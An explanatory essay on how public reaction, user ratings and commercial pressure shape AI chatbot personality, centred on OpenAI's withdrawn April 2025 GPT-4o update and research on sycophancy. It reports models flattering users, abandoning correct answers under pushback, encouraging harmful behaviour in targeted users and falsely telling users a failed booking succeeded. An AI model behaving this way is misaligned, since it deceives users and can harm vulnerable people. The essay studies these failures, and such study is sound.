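# How press coverage, reviews and consumer demand shape the personality of AI models

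## What model personality is and how developers change it

Model personality is the stable pattern in an AI model's tone, warmth, humour and bluntness, and in how readily it agrees or refuses. The companies behind the main chat assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, deliberately shape this personality during training, largely by scoring the model's answers and making the high-scoring kinds more likely. They also follow launch reviews, press stories, social media complaints, app ratings and competitors' sales, and sometimes change a model afterwards. It is often hard to tell whether the public reaction caused the change, because developers revise their models all the time and for many reasons. ChatGPT is one product, but OpenAI replaces the models inside it (such as GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant), some of them within months.

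### One question, three manners

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) asked several versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download and retrain, "Where can I buy steroids?" The standard version replied, "I can't help with that." A version that the researchers had made sarcastic guessed that the user was planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and mentioned legal supplements that don't require "shady dealers". A caring version gently suggested healthier approaches. The three replies have roughly the same content, a refusal to say where to buy steroids, but they differ in manner. People are describing this manner when they call one assistant cold and another fun.

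Manner and content are harder to separate than they appear in this example. One of the eleven personas in the same study was a sycophantic one that always agreed with the user, praised them lavishly and excused their mistakes. Sycophancy is a tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, so a sycophantic model responds to a bad essay with a different verdict as well as a nicer tone.

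A model can also adapt its tone to the context while keeping a stable personality. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it wants for Claude, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) hope for warmth, playful wit, directness and curiosity. They expect Claude to be more playful in casual conversation and more precise in technical work, while its core character stays the same.

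### The means of changing it

A model first learns from an enormous amount of raw text. Developers then set most of its behaviour and manner in post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of this process. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a prompt, and the training system scores them and updates the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Each score is called a reward signal. OpenAI uses many at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written guidelines, and whether users like it.

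The weights on those signals matter as much as the signals. In an invented case with only two signals, correctness and user liking, the total score is a weighted sum. A terse answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for liking, while a chatty answer that gets a detail wrong scores 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the terse answer wins by 0.80 to 0.58. With equal weights, the chatty one wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Over many thousands of prompts, this change in weights will make the model chattier, even if the example answers and the definitions of both signals stay the same.

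Anthropic describes a similar sequence for Claude, except that the model first trains on synthetic documents that fit the constitution, before the example answers and the reinforcement learning. The big developers don't publish their full methods for training personality, so the experiment by Maiya and colleagues is useful. They started each persona from about ten first-person sentences, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease" for the humorous one. A second model answered prompts in the character those sentences described, and the model in training gave plain answers to the same prompts. Training then pushed the model away from the plain answers and towards the in-character ones. Finally, it trained on 12,000 texts in which it had described itself or talked to a copy of itself.

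To see what had changed, the researchers repeatedly told a model to adopt one of two traits without revealing its choice, and had another model guess which one it had picked. Across three models from different makers, the resulting rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before the training and 0.87 after it. Training based on the same short text thus made quite different models more similar in character, with little or no loss on standard tests of ability. These were small models, and a flagship model may be harder to change, but the result suggests that a developer can change a model's manner without making it much less capable.

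Developers can also change a model's personality without retraining it, by rewriting its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the prompt in the Claude apps encourages certain behaviours and that the company updates it periodically. Those updates don't reach customers who build on the model through its programming interface, so a complaint about "Claude" may concern a prompt that only the apps use. Maiya and colleagues found that prompted personas held up less well than trained ones when users tried to break them.

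Developers can also let users change a model's manner through personality settings in the product. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that one default can't capture every preference when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) lists styles such as "Friendly", "Candid" and "Quirky", and iClarified's *OpenAI Adds Granular Personality and Tone Controls to ChatGPT* (2025) describes separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

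Finally, the bluntest tool developers have is choosing which models to offer. When a company retires a model, users lose its personality too, and OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* warns them that tone and style may shift as a result. Developers can also add models. In May 2025 OpenAI added GPT-4.1, until then a model for programmers, to ChatGPT "by popular demand", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

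These tools work at very different speeds:

| Means | Typical time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | Hours | OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt late on a Sunday night in April 2025 to curb a flattering update to GPT-4o |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day | The full reversal of that update began on the Monday and took around 24 hours |
| Repeat the post-training of an existing model | Weeks to months | GPT-4o had five major updates to personality and helpfulness in about a year |
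| Retire a model | Two weeks to three months of notice | OpenAI gave 15 days for GPT-4o, 30 for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3 |
| Change the rewards behind the next model | Until the next release, or the one after | GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI traced a verbal habit to a faulty reward |

A company that responds quickly to bad press has therefore probably edited the prompt or reversed a recent change. Two days is almost certainly too short to retrain a model from scratch.

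### Official and unofficial signals

A user signal is official when the developer collects it by a set method and uses it in training or in a launch decision. OpenAI's examples are thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. It gathers these in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users who get a new version with those of users who get the old one. Since the April 2025 update, the thumbs ratings can also serve as a reward signal in training.

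Reviews, press stories, social media posts, app ratings and competitors' sales are not part of any training formula, but they act as an unofficial reward signal when they lead a developer to change the model. An important difference is that a real reward signal scores a particular answer, and the training algorithm uses that score automatically. A one-star rating or a column about how preachy a chatbot has become isn't tied to any particular answer, so someone at the company has to read it, guess which answers provoked it, and decide whether the critic has a point.

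Unofficial signals therefore work through people at the developer, who can change the weights on the rewards, edit the prompt, bring back an old model, or add a test so that the next version can't launch with the same fault. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. Testing has since become broader. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec, the public document on their intended behaviour, which covers personality and style as well as honesty and safety.

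OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback as one of four recurring reasons for revising the document, along with problems that staff find during development, policy changes, and new products. Any employee can propose a change, and researchers, communications staff, and legal staff all give input. An accepted change can be in the document for some time before a model trained on it is released.

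Sales are the most awkward of the unofficial signals. In the Model Spec, OpenAI commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Askell and colleagues acknowledge the pressure more openly, writing that Anthropic has "a commercial incentive that might affect what dispositions and traits we elicit". They admit a motive, but this does not show that any particular trait came from it.

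### The loop, with goblins

A developer releases a model, people react, and the developer learns of some of their reactions. The developer then decides whether to change the model. If it does, people react to the new version.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one pass through this loop in unusual detail. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, but OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time.

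A few months later, users and staff noticed even more mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4, and a second analysis traced them to a ChatGPT personality setting called "Nerdy". The setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward signal for "Nerdy" tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers without them. The habit then spread to conversations where users hadn't chosen the setting, probably in part because later training reused the model's own answers as examples. OpenAI retired the setting, removed the reward and filtered the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added a line to the prompt in Codex, its programming tool, to curb the habit.

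The easiest step to overlook here is how the developer comes to notice a quirk. Users had complained about overfamiliarity, and goblins were added to the list because one employee had seen the model mention them. Other tics that were just as common may well have gone unmeasured because they hadn't annoyed anyone involved in choosing what to measure. OpenAI also acknowledges that some people found the goblins delightful, and users who like a quirk don't usually write in about it.

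The reaction to a change can be the opposite of the one that prompted it. Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* that in December 2026 OpenAI was correcting a model that had stopped using people's names after OpenAI told it to use them less. Retiring a model sets off a similar reaction. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that when OpenAI set the date in November 2026, fans called the replacement inferior.

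### Three grades of evidence

The goblin story is easy to follow because OpenAI told it. Usually an outsider sees a complaint, then a change, and has to work out whether the complaint led to the change. Evidence of such a link comes in three grades. Suppose reviewers complain that Juniper, an invented assistant, ends every reply with a pun.

- **Stated link.** The developer says that the reaction caused the change. Juniper's release notes read: "Many of you told us the puns were too much, so we've cut them."
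- **Matched link.** The developer gives no reason, but the change fits a specific earlier complaint. The next version of Juniper drops the closing puns and leaves the rest of its humour alone.
- **Suggested link.** Only the order of events points to the reaction. Two weeks after the reviews, Juniper gets an update with "improved style". Its replies are shorter and more formal all round, and there happen to be fewer puns.

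A stated link is the strongest of these, but it deserves some suspicion because companies like to look as if they listen. The statement may also be vague. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, "directly reflects user feedback" on tone and conversational flow. That feedback could be angry posts, or it could be thumbs ratings and A/B tests, in which case the change came from the official signals.

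Matched and suggested links each have three rival explanations to rule out. One is that internal tests found the same fault. *Character training*, an Interconnects essay on industry practice, estimates that the leading laboratories have ten or more internal evaluations for each public one, so they will often know about a problem before reviewers do. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model within a week of releasing it, and said this was because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. Without that explanation, the withdrawal could have been wrongly attributed to any public complaints made that week.

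The change may also have been under way before the complaints. An update in August 2026 gave ChatGPT a more consistent tone, but OpenAI presented this as part of bringing its quick and slow modes closer together, in the same release as work on factual accuracy. A redesign like that can fix what people complained about without being a response to them.

Cost is another factor. In January 2026 OpenAI cut the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem before it answers, and explained that users prefer faster responses. They may well, but shorter thinking also takes less computing power, which the company pays for, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much each reason counted. The same difficulty arises when models are retired. OpenAI attributed the retirement of o3 and GPT-4.5 to their limited use and its wish to serve newer models better, which involves both demand and how the company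 allocates its machines.

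## When user ratings and public reaction disagreed over ChatGPT in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. This is probably the best-documented case of a developer reversing a personality change during a public outcry. It also suggests that listening to users is not enough. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings, tested it on a small number of users, and found that they liked it.

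OpenAI published a short account of the episode on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The three accounts mostly agree, except on what testers noticed before launch.

### How the update came to reward flattery

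According to the 29 April account, OpenAI wanted to make GPT-4o's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and has not published the weights.

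An invented example shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the total reward is R = primary + w × thumbs, where w is the weight on the thumbs signal. Someone asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

- Honest answer: R = 0.8 + 0.5w
- Flattering answer: R = 0.6 + 0.9w

The flattering answer scores higher when 0.6 + 0.9w is greater than 0.8 + 0.5w, which happens when the weight w is above 0.5. At a weight of 0.4, the honest answer still scores higher, 1.00 to 0.96. At 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.14 to 1.10, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

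The threshold of 0.5 is the gap between the two answers on the primary reward (0.2) divided by the gap on thumbs (0.4). If the primary scores are nearly equal, a tiny weight on thumbs is enough to put the flattering answer ahead. With primary scores of 0.80 and 0.78, this happens once w exceeds 0.05. Scores are most likely to be this close on questions with no checkable answer, such as whether a poem is any good or whether to quit a job.

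The same arithmetic helps explain how each change could have looked beneficial on its own, as OpenAI reported. With w at 0.4, the honest answer still wins when the thumbs signal is the only change. If an unrelated change raises the flattering answer's primary reward from 0.6 to 0.68, the honest answer also wins without the thumbs signal, by 0.80 to 0.68. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 1.04 to 1.00, a problem that a team testing each change separately would not have seen.

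Meta has published the weights it gave to different rewards in a similar experiment. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. They used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). They compared three versions of the chatbot, with the Love reward weighted 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

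The two versions that gave weight to hearts received 9.7% and 28% more of them than the version that ignored them, but their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. Their tone became more cheerful and bubbly. People often give a heart to a friendly farewell, so the version with the highest weight also started saying goodbye needlessly. "Bye" appeared in 2.8% of its answers, against 0.72% in the baseline.

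Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages got a heart, so the 28% increase was a rise from roughly 1.00 to 1.28 hearts per thousand messages. This very small part of users' behaviour had changed the manner of the whole model. Meta used hearts where OpenAI used thumbs ratings, and their models went wrong in different ways. Meta's cut conversations short, while OpenAI's testers found theirs too eager to keep them going. But both models became more pleasing and lost some quality.

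### Why the tests didn't stop it

OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of the April update and ran A/B tests with users on the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The objections came from staff who talk to each new model before launch, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". OpenAI wrote that some of these testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true, since OpenAI acknowledges having discussed the risk of sycophancy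 in GPT-4o "for a while". But if the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

OpenAI's launch process did not include a sycophancy test, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Without one, OpenAI had to choose between good test results and the unease of a few experienced people. It launched the model because trial users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

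The A/B test was also a poor check on this fault because its measures included thumbs ratings. If a model has learned to earn thumbs-ups by flattering people, a test that counts thumbs-ups will record the flattery as an improvement.

At Meta, by contrast, an A/B test caught a faulty model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chat model that Meta tuned to increase engagement. For version 12, the reward model preferred the new answers 70.7% of the time on prompts from users but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testing. When Meta tested that version on real users, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The test exposed the problem because the new version put users off. Users enjoyed HH's fault, at least at first, so the same kind of test had little chance of exposing it.

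According to One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion*, OpenAI told people in public and in private that the sycophancy was a mistake, not an attempt to manipulate users' feelings. That is quite plausible. But by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure inside the company, and choosing the version that brings people back can select for flattery without anyone intending it.

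### Five days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It expected users to find the change subtle, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The post had over 3.3 million views within three days, according to Know Your Meme.

People replied with screenshots. One user had asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT responded that it had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* recounts that another user said they had saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats, and the chatbot appeared to reassure them. Some users deliberately worded their prompts to sound unintelligent and still got a lot of praise.

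Altman quickly accepted the criticism. On Friday 25 April he agreed with a user who had called GPT-4o "very yes-man like lately" and said he would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become ‘annoying.’ Here's why* (2025). On Sunday 27 April he wrote that the last couple of updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying".

Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces both versions, which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt instructed the model to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one instructed it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first blamed the old prompt for the problem, but the company later said that the "vibe" line wasn't the cause and that the edit was a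 temporary workaround. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder (2025), doubted that prompting could do much, since sycophancy learned in training is built into a model's weights.

OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday 28 April. By Tuesday it had reached free users, and paying subscribers were next, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

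The rollback restored GG, the update from late March, which still had the problem and was one of the "last couple of" updates Altman had referred to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had improved ChatGPT's maths, science and coding. The most extreme version was gone within a week, but ChatGPT remained too agreeable with some people through the spring and summer.

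### What moved OpenAI

OpenAI's explanation of its decision is vague. The company says it spent the two days after launch "monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", and that by Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. As with GPT-5.3 Instant, "user feedback" could mean posts, ratings or both.

Still, the internal signals that OpenAI has described were mostly favourable before the launch, and it had no sycophancy test to run afterwards. The obvious new information that weekend was the public reaction. Altman had already agreed with a critic on the Friday, before the two days of monitoring were over, and Sunday's prompt edit targeted the same fault that people were mocking. In its first account, OpenAI also thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this", but did not say that they caused the rollback. This is therefore a very strong matched link,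 and nearly a stated one.

Explanations other than public reaction are weaker here than usual. OpenAI had just launched the update, so it is very unlikely to have planned the reversal before the complaints, and nothing suggests that it acted to save money. Internal testing is the only serious alternative, because the Model Behavior team had found the fault first, but their objection hadn't been enough to stop the launch. The public reaction probably led OpenAI to reconsider that objection. Usage data may also have contributed, but OpenAI hasn't published any from that weekend.

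The public reaction, including the soggy-cereal screenshots, could show OpenAI that something was wrong, but not what had caused it. That Monday, teams met in a "war room" to examine what had gone into HH, and concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

### Why the same public gave opposite verdicts

Ratings and public reaction disagreed partly because a thumbs-up rates only one reply. A user who enjoys a compliment about a business plan has little reason to rate it down. If ChatGPT keeps giving compliments, even for a question about laundry, the earlier praise looks worthless, but no button lets the user report that. OpenAI similarly said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

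This can't be the whole explanation, because the A/B tests also measured behaviour over more than one day, and people came back to HH more often. But people can return to a product without approving of it. Someone can use an assistant daily because it is good at spreadsheets, even if its manner irritates them, or return for the praise while trusting it less.

The privacy of the ratings probably mattered too. A user whose own idea is praised may well think they deserve the praise, and Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Someone who sees a screenshot of ChatGPT admiring a stranger's terrible café idea has no stake in the compliment, and can also work out that the compliments they received meant very little. Once the joke had spread, people began writing silly prompts to see how far the praise would go, which trial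 users had much less reason to do.

The size of the audience also mattered. OpenAI hasn't said how many people were in its trial, but suppose there were 200,000, and one user in 100,000 got an answer absurd enough to post. The trial would produce two posts, and each would look like an isolated oddity. At the same rate, ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time would produce 5,000. Altman had also just announced an update, so people knew what to blame.

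"The same public" is a slight simplification, because the people who complained were, in Hill and Valentino-DeVries' phrase, OpenAI's "most vocal users", and the people who click thumbs up or down are also a self-selected group. Nobody has published a survey showing that most users disliked HH, and it's quite possible that most didn't mind it. Some people certainly liked an agreeable ChatGPT. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of users still chose it every day, according to Fortune (2026).

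OpenAI may have sided with a loud minority against the average user. Its decision can be defended on the grounds that flattery can harm people even when they enjoy it. Arguing that the minority was more representative would be a weaker defence. OpenAI wrote that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, at a time when many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

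The people most at risk from flattery were unlikely to be mocking it. In March 2025, a month before HH, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, which turned out to be an early warning. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized, and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so it can't account for all of these cases. The older, less obvious sycophancy attracted far fewer jokes but may have done more damage.

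### What became of the reforms

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality and other behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, run an "alpha" phase for volunteers in some cases, and publish fuller release notes. By late 2026 its record on these promises was mixed.

Public complaints about ChatGPT's sycophancy, which began as mockery on social media, led OpenAI to test for it and train against it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with GPT-5 that August, describes how the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers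 were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users with GPT-5.

The figures from real traffic are more convincing, because a model trained against a sycophancy score should do well on a similar test. Even so, a model could learn to avoid the flattery that the grader detects and keep subtler forms.

Later testing also looked beyond single replies to longer patterns. Starting with GPT-5.1 in late 2025, OpenAI's standard pre-launch safety checks covered emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) adds tests in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model, to catch problems that emerge only over many exchanges. It gives no separate sycophancy score, so outsiders can't use it to tell whether the improvement in GPT-5 lasted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did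 better than its predecessor in the same kind of simulated conversation.

The promise to block launches is harder to check, since a company has little reason to announce a model that it held back. OpenAI did introduce alignment tests that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding agent, but those tests concern what an agent does with its access, not how it talks to people. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on offline tests about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers during online trials and launched it with a promise to keep monitoring. This fault was different from flattery, and OpenAI disclosed it, but the company had again launched a model that did well in a trial on real users despite a warning from another test.

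There is no clear public record of the opt-in alpha phase. OpenAI had said only that it planned one "in some cases", so it may have run small trials without publicising them. It did keep a related promise from its first account, to offer a choice of personality settings.

OpenAI also remained interested in how often people return. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo that listed, among other goals, increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

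## Why people's approval rewards flattery

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update, so it could only estimate how much the thumbs ratings had contributed to the flattery. Since 2023, researchers have studied the question under more controlled conditions, and they usually find that people rate answers higher when the answers take their side. But people also rate accurate answers higher, and which preference is stronger depends on who is rating, what they can check, and what other answer they are offered.

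### Agreement in the training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. All five gave kinder feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it, and sometimes abandoned correct answers under mild pressure. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

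To see whether human ratings could have taught the models this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had used in training. For each pair, a person had marked the better answer. GPT-4 then labelled the pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. The researchers used these labels to predict the human choice:

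P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is the weight people seem to give that feature, and σ converts the total into a probability. If two answers differ in only one feature and its weight is 0.24, people will choose the answer with more of it about 56% of the time.

The strongest features of a response raised its chance of being preferred to about six points above a coin toss. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest, though not always first. Truthfulness helped too. Six points is a small bias in the ratings, but a training system that always pushes towards the higher score can turn it into a large bias in the model.

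People's approval doesn't always reward flattery. Developers often train a preference model to predict which answer people would choose, then use its predictions as a reward. Sharma and colleagues had an early Claude model write up to 32 answers to each question and kept the one that Claude 2's preference model scored highest. This reduced two kinds of sycophancy: adopting a user's wrong answer and repeating a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback became more biased toward their opinions. Some sycophancy was also present before that training, so people's ratings can't be the whole cause.

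The same team tested the preference model on 266 popular misconceptions. It chose a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception over a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually beat the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still won 45% of the time. Crowd workers also preferred the truth, but less reliably as the questions got harder. They had no internet access, but they had an advantage over ordinary users because the mistaken beliefs weren't their own.

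In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, saved at different stages of training. Models trained only on raw text rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, while every post-trained version did. If the user named an alternative, most of the post-trained versions gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. Post-training starts with imitating example answers, before any preference data is used, so the examples themselves may teach a model to back down.

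### Flattery in personal advice

Advice about a personal conflict is much harder for a user to check than the answer to a factual question. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

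In the study's most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that either took their side or criticised them. On a seven-point scale, people with the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the others did, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

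Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people read replies to hypothetical dilemmas, had similar results. One of them also varied the tone, giving some people a warm, informal reply and others a neutral, machine-like one. Which side the reply took affected whether people thought they were in the right, but its tone had no significant effect.

For the live chats, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025 preprint) instructed the flattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may therefore have preferred the flattering one because they liked flattery, or because they disliked a chatbot that condemned them after hearing one side of the story. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies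 as agreement.

### Liking praise or disliking criticism

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged their views, but all three had the same instructions on tone. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance.

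People who chose the agreeable chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the agreeable chatbot scored higher than a neutral one for emotional support and for recognising people's strengths, but not for useful information. A modest majority preferred agreement, and this preference seems to come from how the conversation feels, not only from a dislike of being told off.

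Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tried something closer to a developer's actual choice. They used system prompts to create an "objective" version of GPT-5.4-mini and two sycophantic ones, soft and hard, and compared them with the model's default manner. The prompts had a large effect on standard tests:

| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy on factual questions when the user kept pushing back |
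|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Default | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Hard sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Then 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions, and 198 others used one to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the default. But the sycophantic versions did no better than the default on any of these ratings. An AI grader that wasn't shown which version each person had used gave the finished emails similar scores for all four.

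The two results are consistent if approval rises with agreement up to about the level of an ordinary assistant and then levels off. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the neutral chatbot avoided taking sides. Naveed and Fain's default already agreed with people most of the time, so the sycophantic versions could add less agreement. If so, a developer watching its ratings would gain little by making a current model more flattering, but would see them fall if it made the model more willing to disagree. The levelling off is less certain than the rise, because each version had only about 50 people per task and a small preference for extra flattery could easily have gone undetected.

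### The cost of warmth

Users often ask for warmth, which seems more innocent than flattery. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether developers can make a model warmer without side effects. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's answers from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer tone while keeping the content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers and asked them factual questions.

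The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the originals, and 8.6 points higher on medical questions. The average gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model scored lower on general knowledge. A developer that ran only those tests would probably have concluded that the new personality did not make the models less accurate.

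To check that warmth was responsible, and not just the extra training, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and in some conditions better. A warm system prompt also reduced accuracy, but less consistently than warmth training did.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, a critique from October 2026, disputes this explanation. Based on experiments that included controls trained on the same data, it attributes much of the damage to distribution shift, meaning that the training conversations, whatever their tone, differ from the material the model was previously tuned on. The good results of the cold models seem to conflict with this, but a cold, direct style may improve accuracy a little and so hide the damage from the conversations themselves.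 Comparing warm models with cold ones would then overstate the harm from warmth.

The critique's researchers still found some harm from training for warmth. When they used reinforcement learning to reward empathy, the model became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest about beliefs. They found that the effects of warmth vary with the task, the model and the training method, which is probably the safest reading of both papers. Neither result shows that people prefer the inaccurate answers, but a developer who makes a model warmer in response to complaints about coldness may also make it less accurate or less honest.

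### Learning which users to flatter

Most of these experiments measured what people reward, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on such rewards to see what the models would learn (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Other language models simulated the users, since training a chatbot to manipulate real people would be hard to justify.

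A small Llama model, already trained to be safe, talked to simulated users, who gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The model was trained on those ratings and then talked to more users, and the cycle repeated. Within a few rounds, it had learned to encourage drug use when a user wanted encouragement. In a travel-booking task, where users couldn't see that the booking system had failed, it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

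Not every user rewards such behaviour, so the researchers repeated the therapy-style conversations with a group of users in which only 2% did. The model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2%, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

A small minority is enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 users want encouragement to do something harmful. They give good advice an average score of 0.4 and harmful encouragement a score of 1. The other 980 give good advice 0.8 and harmful encouragement 0.

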